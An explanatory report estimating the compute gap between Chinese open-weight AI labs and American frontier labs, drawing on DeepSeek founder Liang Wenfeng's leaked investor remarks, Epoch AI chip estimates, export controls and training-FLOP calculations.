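# The compute gap between Chinese open-weight labs and American frontier labs, and how much compute AGI would need

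## What is being compared, and why the answer matters

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest AI models that anyone can download, and they build them with far less computing power, or compute, than leading American companies use. The size of this gap, and how much less capable it makes Chinese models, matter for export policy, investment and forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Companies in both countries keep most of their chip counts and training budgets secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

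Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, gave one estimate of the gap on 20 May 2026, when he spoke with investors in the company's first outside funding round. A transcript of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet in late July. According to Zhang's summary in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said that DeepSeek trails the leading American companies by about 12 to 18 months, that it has reached comparable results with around one-twentieth of their computing power, and that every difference in talent, models and applications results from a difference in resources.

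The longest Chinese text in circulation, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, is a full transcript, and its figures are less consistent than the summary's. Within a few sentences, Liang puts the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years, before settling on one to two years. He is more consistent about compute, giving the figure of a twentieth twice in the same passage, so a transcription error is unlikely. But he speaks of a twentieth of "America's" compute, and it is unclear whether he is comparing DeepSeek with one American company or China with the United States, and whether he is counting the chips a company has or the chips it used on a model. He wants to shorten the lag to six months or even three, but thinks it is unrealistic to overtake the Americans across the board while they have at least ten times as much compute.

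Liang's claim that resources explain everything also fits poorly with another of his answers. Asked about post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, he attributed the gap mainly to high-quality labelled data. He thought the bottleneck there was time, because the Americans had started earlier, and said the pace at which China could catch up "isn't set by money or cards", in The Low Down's translation. He also had a reason to present chips as the only thing missing, since he was talking to people whose money he intended to spend on them.

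Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when the press reported on it in late July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for both the meeting and the content. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the text, but their sources said DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. His reaction suggests that the leak was real. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, notes that Liang's pricing rule, which yields a profit of about six times cost, agrees with the 545% margin that DeepSeek published in early 2025. This is weak evidence that the text is authentic, because a forger could have looked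 up the margin.

Even if the meeting was genuine, the reported figures may be inaccurate. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) carries a warning that speech-recognition software produced the text, that an AI system then tidied it, and that names and numbers may be wrong. Some errors are visible. For example, in the full transcript Liang complains that DeepSeek cannot afford to "call" (叫) the largest models, where 李 and 温 print "train" (训). His figures for the American labs would be an outsider's guesses even in a perfect recording, because those labs do not publish them. The minutes are probably good evidence of what DeepSeek's founder believes, but they are much weaker evidence for any single number.

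### The companies

DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models at step-by-step reasoning and made the company famous. Since then, DeepSeek has published its main models under a licence that lets anyone use them, even commercially.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen family of AI models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that other developers have derived more than 100,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face from Qwen, making it the largest family on the site.

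Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and focuses on programming and long tasks that use other software. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. MiniMax, from Shanghai, raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong. It specialises in small, cheap models for programming and agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own.

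On the American side, OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and develops the GPT models, largely on cloud companies' computers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Claude models have been especially strong at programming, a lead that Liang expected to fade quickly. Google's DeepMind division builds the Gemini models. Unlike the other two companies, Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. All three sell access to their best models and keep the parameters secret.

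Not all Chinese labs publish their models' weights, not all labs that do are Chinese, and some Chinese labs have much more compute than others. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its leading models closed. Alibaba publishes much of Qwen but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. Meta, OpenAI and Google, which are American, have published the parameters of some models. Liang told his investors that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, was supplying DeepSeek with about 16,000 of its newest chips, while the big internet companies were perhaps getting more than 100,000. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* takes those companies to be ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The gap between the best open and closed models therefore differs from the gap between the best Chinese and American models, and both differ from the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI. An estimate of one can be badly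 wrong for the others. DeepSeek is the simplest case, because Liang insists that the model it publishes is the same one it runs for its own customers.

### Compute, and what people mean by it

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second at the precision usual in training. Analysts commonly measure other chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed.

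A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training sets the parameters by running enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model and adjusting the numbers after each batch. Most training compute is used before release. Running the finished model, called inference, uses additional compute for every token it reads or writes. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters, the active parameters, for each token. This reduces the compute needed for both training and inference. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion per token.

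When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further. Luong points out that most "open" models are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and often the code. Other companies can serve an open-weight model on their own chips, so greater use doesn't necessarily require more compute from the developer, whereas every query to a closed model has to run on hardware that its developer owns, rents or shares with a partner.

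A lab's fleet, its yearly compute budget and the training compute of one model are different quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. Suppose a lab has 10,000 H100s. That is its fleet, and its top speed is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Chips in practice spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives a yearly budget of

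10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Now suppose the lab trains its main model on half the chips for 60 days. The run uses 5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP, about 8% of the yearly budget. The rest goes to experiments, abandoned runs, smaller models and serving customers. A rival with twenty times as many chips might train a model with five times the compute, or fifty times, depending on how it divides its chips among these uses.

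The published ratios differ widely. Luong lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest American training run of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Qwen3-Max as the largest Chinese one, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, a factor of 33. For spending in the same year, she cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of at least $350 billion by four American technology companies and less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers, a factor of about nine. She also cites a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for Chinese spending, which would bring the factor below four. Liang compared active parameters, roughly 800 billion in the largest models and tens of billions in China's, and got a factor of ten. His figure of one twentieth falls within this range, but each of these ratios measures something different and none of them confirms it.

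Liang put DeepSeek's fleet at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or their equivalent, but most of them had arrived only a month or two before the meeting. Multiplying the whole fleet by a full year would therefore greatly overstate the compute DeepSeek had when it built the models it was then selling.

Liang distinguished between compute for training and compute for research. To train a model with 800 billion active parameters, he said, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, "and that is only training". A lab could force such a run through, but it could not do the research that should come first. The compute used for experiments is easy to overlook because no model card lists it. Liang also worried that a lab that managed to train a model of that size might not be able to afford to use it.

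### The export controls

Much of the Chinese shortage results from American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it mostly refuses them. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. It applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both their own speed and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, until the department restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which was much slower for training but good for running models. In December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, which hurt Chinese chipmakers as well as importers. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December said it would allow sales of the stronger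 H200 to approved customers.

The controls alone do not determine how many chips a Chinese lab has. A company may have bought chips before a rule took effect, may rent them abroad, or may get them in spite of the rules. ChinaTalk highlighted a remark in the minutes that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips" and so needs Huawei's less than its competitors do. If the transcription is right, any count based on legal sales would miss some of DeepSeek's chips. Money is also a limit, and Liang named lower investment alongside the trade restrictions as a cause of the shortage.

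### Keeping pace, and reaching AGI

The comparison raises two questions: whether a lab with much less compute can keep pace with the leaders, and whether the chips already installed supply enough compute for AGI. Liang distinguished between them when an investor asked how long AGI would take. He thought Chinese models could match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, but that this would not yet be AGI.

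How much compute AGI would need depends on what counts as AGI. The Commission for which Luong writes sets a very high bar by requiring systems that match people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Liang wants a model that keeps learning after training, as a new employee learns a job over two months, and that can then develop its own successor. He believes that nobody has found a method for this yet and that looking for one takes ideas and only a few chips. He also believes that larger models will keep getting better, with no limit in sight. The first belief suggests that today's hardware might be enough once someone has the right idea, but the second gives no reason to think so.

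How much a twentyfold gap in compute matters depends on how much compute AGI would need. Three invented requirements show this for the lab above, with its 10,000 H100s, and a rival that has 200,000 and uses them equally well. If training an AGI took 10²⁶ FLOP and each lab gave the run all its chips, the rival would need about two weeks and the small lab nine or ten months. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the rival would need five months and the small lab eight years, so only the rival could train one in a reasonable time. At 10²⁹ FLOP, even the rival would need forty years, and both labs would have to wait for more chips or better methods.

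If AGI needs more compute than any existing fleet of chips provides, its date depends heavily on how fast companies can build data centres, and the countries that control chips and electricity have strong influence over who builds it. If an existing fleet is already large enough, AGI depends on finding the right method. Methods spread through papers, published weights and people who change jobs, and nobody can predict from construction schedules when someone will find the right one. Restrictions on new chip sales would then come too late to deny the necessary hardware to a lab that already had it, though they could still limit how many experiments the lab could do and how many copies of the finished system it could run.

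How chips are distributed among labs matters as much as the total number. Even if the world's data centres together have enough compute for AGI, that doesn't help a lab that controls only one of them, and a fleet large enough for Google may be far too small for DeepSeek. A claim that existing chips are enough has to specify whose chips, and whether they are enough only to train one AGI or also to run it at a useful scale.

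## Estimating how much compute each lab has

Outsiders estimate a lab's compute from what the lab and its suppliers disclose, such as electricity use, cloud bills and chip sales. The steps are to choose exactly what to count and on what date, gather the evidence, convert it to H100-equivalents, check the answer against a different kind of evidence, and give the result as a range.

### Choosing what to count

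Compute estimates can count the chips that a lab or country owns, or the chips it can use. Google owns far more compute than its lab, DeepMind, can use. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Google had bought about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 3.4 million of these were running, because new chips take months to install. Google rents many of them to cloud customers and uses others for search and advertising. Epoch therefore assigns DeepMind roughly 46% of the running chips, or 1.6 million, but thinks the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so counting only the chips they own would show them with almost no compute.

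The date of an estimate matters because labs' chip fleets grow so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. At that pace, comparing one lab's December figure with another's June figure can double or halve the ratio between them.

Epoch converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice the 10¹⁵ given earlier, which was for the longer numbers usually used in training. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s, because each is about 2.3 times as fast. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.66.

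### Turning evidence into chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time, and it did so in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn gigawatts into chips, an analyst needs to know how much power each chip takes and which chips the lab has. Epoch assumes 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200, including each chip's share of the server and the equipment around it. From Nvidia's sales, it infers that OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each newer one. Such a group of 2.48 chips provides

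1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents

and draws

1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts,

which works out at about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million. Epoch's full model, which also counts older chips and lets each assumption vary, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The main weakness of this method is that "power" can mean several things. The chips' rated power is only about half of what a data centre draws, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. OpenAI didn't say whether its 1.9 gigawatts covered the computers alone or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch thinks it covered the computers alone. If it covered the whole site, OpenAI had little more than a million H100-equivalents.

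The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI may have wanted to keep this number low. Epoch estimates that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. This gives Anthropic an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

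An analyst can also divide what a lab spends by what a chip costs to rent:

chips = spending per year ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours).

Anthropic reportedly paid $2.5 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Its spending was rising throughout 2024, and Epoch estimates that it had reached a rate of $3.58 billion a year by the end of that year. At $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent about 209,000 of them. Using the 2024 total instead gives 146,000, which is closer to Anthropic's average fleet during the year. The hourly price is also uncertain, since long contracts are cheaper than short ones and cloud companies don't publish the discounts they give their largest customers.

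Spending figures are most reliable when they come from a share prospectus, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in one. But prospectuses rarely state how much compute a company has. Zhipu and MiniMax published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the 2025 figures covered six months for Zhipu and nine for MiniMax, so full-year totals have to be extrapolated. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, slightly more than earlier press reports had given. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't give the share of compute from each type of chip or the number of gigawatts used, so an analyst still has to guess the price per chip.

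Signed contracts are poor evidence of how much compute a lab has now. The $518 billion that The Korea Times says Anthropic plans to spend on computing in the coming year is almost certainly a total for many years. Tom's Hardware lists contracts that run as late as 2036 and puts the average cost of the five largest at about $103 billion a year. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a nearly identical total as the value of deals signed.

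Chip sales are most useful for setting an upper limit on the labs' combined compute. Epoch AI uses the delay between sale and installation to estimate that chips worth 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Its estimates for the five largest American labs add up to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of that total, so they are within the limit. Sales figures are much less useful for estimating a single lab's compute, because they show who bought the chips and not who uses them.

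A leak may be the only evidence of how much compute a private Chinese company has, and leaks lose precision as people repeat them. For example, Zhang's summary refers to DeepSeek's 20,000 "H-series" equivalents, while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* refers to 20,000 H100s. The H-series also includes the slower H20, so the two figures could describe quite different amounts of compute.

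Comparing estimates from different methods can reveal mistakes in either. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch's spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power capacity. For Anthropic, the evidence seems to conflict. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests several possible explanations, including that Anthropic's growth came late in the year or that its Amazon and Google chips are cheaper. The prospectus supports late growth, since it shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Divided among 1.19 million H100-equivalents, that is about $1.70 per hour for each, or less if the fleet was still growing. Epoch's range for long rentals in 2025 was $1.30 to $1.60, so the spending is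 consistent with a fleet of more than a million H100-equivalents.

### DeepSeek against OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppose that each of DeepSeek's 20,000 equivalents is worth one H100. Dividing Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 by this number gives

OpenAI: 1,740,000 ÷ 20,000 = 87

Anthropic: 1,190,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 60.

These ratios are too low, because they compare Liang's figure for May 2026 with American figures for the end of 2025. Most of DeepSeek's chips were new in May, so it probably had fewer than 10,000 at the end of 2025, which would put the ratios at that date above 170 for OpenAI and 115 for Anthropic. If both American companies' fleets kept growing three- to fourfold a year, then by 20 May OpenAI had 2.7 to 3 million H100-equivalents, or 130 to 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and Anthropic had 1.8 to 2 million, or 90 to 100 times as much.

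For the comparison by spending, DeepSeek has not published a compute bill, but renting 20,000 H100s for a year at $1.50 per hour would cost

20,000 × $1.50 × 8,760 ≈ $263 million.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 62 times as much. For Anthropic, which spent $7.33 billion, the ratio is only 28, less than half the ratio based on chips.

Most of this difference comes from timing. Anthropic's fleet grew almost sixfold during 2025, so its bill for the year paid for far fewer chips, on average, than it had in December. The $263 million for DeepSeek is calculated as if it had all of its chips for a full year. The ratio rises to 68 if we use Anthropic's spending rate for the first half of 2026, $17.9 billion a year.

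Price differences can also distort the ratio. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls. If DeepSeek paid that premium, its spending would be about $420 million and the ratio would fall to 43, even though both companies would have the same amount of compute as before. Comparing spending therefore tends to understate how far a Chinese lab is behind in compute.

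None of these ratios is close to Liang's figure of twenty. Twenty times 20,000 is 400,000, roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. If he was right about DeepSeek's chips, his ratio cannot describe the two companies' fleets in May 2026. He may have been using old figures or comparing the compute used for particular models.

The 20,000 figure may also be too low. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis estimating that the real cost behind DeepSeek's R1 was about $1.6 billion and that the company bought many chips before the controls took effect. At an illustrative $40,000 per installed chip, that would be 40,000 chips by early 2025, whereas Liang's remarks imply fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. Both could be right if many of the chips were H20s or if much of the money was spent on other things. If DeepSeek had between 20,000 and 40,000, then, allowing for Epoch's uncertainty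 about the American labs' compute, OpenAI had about 50 to 190 times DeepSeek's compute in May 2026 and Anthropic about 30 to 145 times.

DeepSeek's funding round raised about $7.4 billion, according to Zhang, nearly the same amount Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Rental prices also cast doubt on one of Liang's claims. Zhang reports him as saying that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all the new money on compute. He thought this would take 50,000 GB300 chips. A 2025 survey that Epoch cites put the rental price of a GB300 at about $3.96 per hour, so renting 50,000 of them for a year would cost $1.7 billion, less than a quarter of the money raised. Liang was probably including the cost of the research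 that has to come first, or allowing for the difficulty of getting such chips in China at any price.

### The published ratios compared

Four ratios are widely quoted. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares what three companies spent. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave his estimate at a Beijing conference in January 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks. UBS analysts compared capital spending, in figures Mint reported the same month. The AI Futures Project estimated each country's share of the world's advanced chips.

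| Source | US advantage | What it compares | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | More than 10 times | Compute spending in 2025 by Anthropic and by MiniMax and Zhipu together | Anthropic was spending over five times as fast by the third quarter of 2026 |
| Lin, in ChinaTalk | 10 to 100 times | American compute and "ours", without a stated method | OpenAI had about 50 to 190 times DeepSeek's compute in May 2026 |
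| UBS, in Mint | About 10 times | Capital spending in 2025 by large internet companies | ByteDance secured a $30 billion loan in September 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | National shares of advanced chips in 2024: 75% and 15% | Five American companies alone owned 71% of tracked AI compute at the end of 2025 |

Epoch's ratio implies that MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than $680 million on compute in 2025. At $1.50 per hour, that would be enough to rent at most about 52,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year. To keep the ratio from growing, the two companies would have had to increase their spending more than fivefold by the third quarter of 2026.

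Lin's estimate is an impression, and it isn't clear whether "ours" meant Alibaba's compute or China's. It fits the comparison with DeepSeek if Lin meant Alibaba's, but it is high if Lin meant China's. The AI Futures Project's shares imply that the United States had only five times as much compute as China in 2024, and Epoch AI's newer data don't suggest that the ratio has changed by anything close to tenfold since then. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. These companies rent chips to customers in many countries, so their share isn't the same as the share that Americans use.

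UBS estimated that China's internet leaders had around $57 billion in capital spending in 2025, which falls between the two estimates for Chinese spending that Luong cites. Capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers, and in Alibaba's case for parts of a shopping business. If Chinese companies really pay 60% more for compute than American companies do, spending a tenth as much gets them only about a sixteenth of the compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly as much as all of China's internet leaders invested the year before.

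The US can have five times China's compute while OpenAI has a hundred times DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek has such a small part of China's compute. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and that DeepSeek had barely 1%. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the compute running at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would have been less than 0.2% of it, even if all of them had arrived by then. The national ratio matters more if a government can pool its companies' chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers a tenth of the world's compute in one project, and the leading American company would have at most twice as much.

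### What the counts miss

Huawei's chips are the hardest to place on a common scale, because Liang seems to have made two incompatible claims about them. He said that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, though OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that he didn't say whether this applied to training, serving users or some particular task. But 張's *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解* reports him also saying that Huawei's 950 "supernode", a large system of linked chips, can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price.

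The public specifications explain most of the contradiction. Huawei exhibited a version of the system with 1,024 chips in Shanghai in July 2026. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) gives its speed as 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. That is about 977 trillion per chip, or 0.49 of an H100, and Epoch AI also rates the chip at about half an H100. Since a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, it takes about five Ascend 950s to match one. If Liang meant Nvidia's current chips, his four-to-one ratio is therefore roughly right, though slightly generous to Huawei. Against an H100, the ratio is about two to one.

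The full SuperPod connects 8,192 of these chips and is about as fast as 4,000 H100s. Nvidia's GB300 rack connects 72 chips. If a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, the rack is about as fast as 180 H100s, so one SuperPod equals about 22 racks. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking far more of them, and a customer with enough space and electricity may care only about the speed of the whole machine. A fleet's compute, measured in H100s, is the number of Huawei chips multiplied by about a half. Counting a SuperPod as one Nvidia rack would understate Huawei's compute by a factor of 22, while counting each Huawei chip as a GB300 would overstate it by a factor of five.

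Even when the systems perform equally, total compute also depends on how many exist. Epoch expects Huawei's compute output in 2026 to be less than 4% of Nvidia's. OKDIARIO's headline, *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships*, turns Liang's performance ratio into a sales ratio, which suggests that Huawei outsells Nvidia. The article contains no such sales figures.

The estimate for DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips depends on the conversion used. At 0.49 H100s each, they equal about 7,900 H100s. Liang reportedly equated them with 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, which would be about 10,100 H100s. It isn't clear whether he included them in DeepSeek's reported total of 20,000. If he did, they make up 40% to 50% of that total. If he didn't, the fleet is 40% to 50% larger than reported, and the American labs' advantage is about a third smaller.

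It is also unclear how useful the chips are for training. Huawei planned to release a version for part of the work of answering users in early 2026 and the training version in the last quarter, so DeepSeek was probably not getting the training version in May. Mint reported in January that DeepSeek had tried training its new flagship model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results unacceptable and turned to Nvidia for some of the work. According to Zhang's account of the minutes, DeepSeek's own programming tools now run on Huawei's chips with a loss of only 1% to 2%. This may reflect real progress, but the claim comes from DeepSeek, which was seeking investment and depended on Huawei for supply.

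H100-equivalents also ignore memory and the links between chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a thousand gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. These must be split across chips that constantly exchange results, which is much faster within one linked system than between systems. The best older eight-chip servers can hold a model about the size of Kimi K2, while Nvidia's 72-chip racks can hold one with 20 trillion parameters or more. One such rack equals 22 or 23 eight-chip H100 servers in H100-equivalents, but only the rack can run very large models at a useful speed. Huawei's SuperPods also link many chips into one system, so they might help Chinese labs more than their speed alone suggests, once Huawei can make enough of them. Huawei planned to offer the full version only from the last quarter of 2026.

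Rented chips are easy to count twice or miss entirely. Mint reported that Chinese companies had sought access in 2025 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the GB200's generation) in third countries, and were discussing renting the next generation in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. An estimate based on ownership would assign these chips to the data-centre company or its country, and none of them to the Chinese lab. An estimate of usable compute has to add them to the total of the lab that rents them and subtract them from the owner's total, as Epoch does when it subtracts the chips Google rents to Anthropic from DeepMind's total. Nobody has published enough about most Chinese labs' rental contracts to make this adjustment.

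Evidence of chip smuggling comes mainly from trade statistics. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each, four times as many as Liang said DeepSeek had. The figures don't show who received the servers, and some of the difference could come from how the two countries classify goods. A careful analyst would include these chips in the upper end of a range for China but not in a central estimate for a particular lab.

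### How labs divide their compute

Two labs with equal fleets can have very different amounts of compute left for research after serving users. According to Epoch, OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025, after using the larger share for R&D in 2024. OpenAI therefore had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025, 45 times DeepSeek's entire fleet in May 2026.

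Anthropic gives research an even larger share. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access took up to another 7%, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low share for serving them partly reflects how it chose to ration its chips.

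*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models account for most of labs' research compute. Epoch had found the same pattern at OpenAI in 2024, and the prospectuses of MiniMax and Zhipu show it in China too. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3's final training run excludes this earlier work, so it is a poor guide to the company's total research spending. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that copying the leaders' methods has removed only part of their need for experiments.

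Lin told the Beijing conference that meeting delivery commitments used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research on the next generation. Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses 27% of it to serve users, while the Chinese lab uses 80%. The ratio of what remains for research is

(10 × 0.73) ÷ (1 × 0.20) ≈ 37.

So a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a nearly fortyfold gap in research compute. The 80% figure is made up, since Lin gave no number, but any lab that has to serve many customers with few chips faces the same problem.

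DeepSeek tries to limit how much compute it uses to serve users. Liang told investors that the company didn't need to put much effort into products for consumers or businesses, and other companies can serve some of the users of its open-weight models. DeepSeek may therefore have more compute for research than a larger rival such as Alibaba can spare for Qwen, even though Alibaba has many more chips.

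## Estimating a training run, and what efficient design saves

Chinese developers publish much more about their models than about their chips, so outsiders can often estimate the compute used in a training run more accurately than the developer's total number of chips. One standard method starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, and the other starts from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

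### The two formulas

The first formula is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from the three passes through the parameters that training makes for each token: one to make a prediction, one to trace the error back through the layers, and one to work out how each parameter should change. Each pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes six operations in total. Running a finished model takes only the first pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

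The second formula is

training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work.

The first formula suits open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters in the published weights and many developers also disclose the number of tokens. American labs keep both numbers secret for their best models, so analysts have to use the second formula or guess. When a developer discloses enough for both formulas, an analyst can solve for utilisation and check whether the figures are consistent.

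DeepSeek did so for V3, the model it turned into R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion tokens, and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By the first formula, pre-training took

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed but have slower links. At their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have done

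(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of about 35%, close to the 40% assumed for the example lab earlier. A result of 90% or 3% would have meant that at least one of the published numbers was wrong. The token count and the hours still rest on DeepSeek's word, and a company could invent a consistent pair, but it could not shrink one of them much without making the other look odd.

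DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice its 16-bit peak. Utilisation was only 17% of that higher peak. An analyst who assumed the usual 40% of the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the correct figure.

Three more estimates use inputs from *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on that model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a large model, Pro, and a small one, Flash. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters.

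| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
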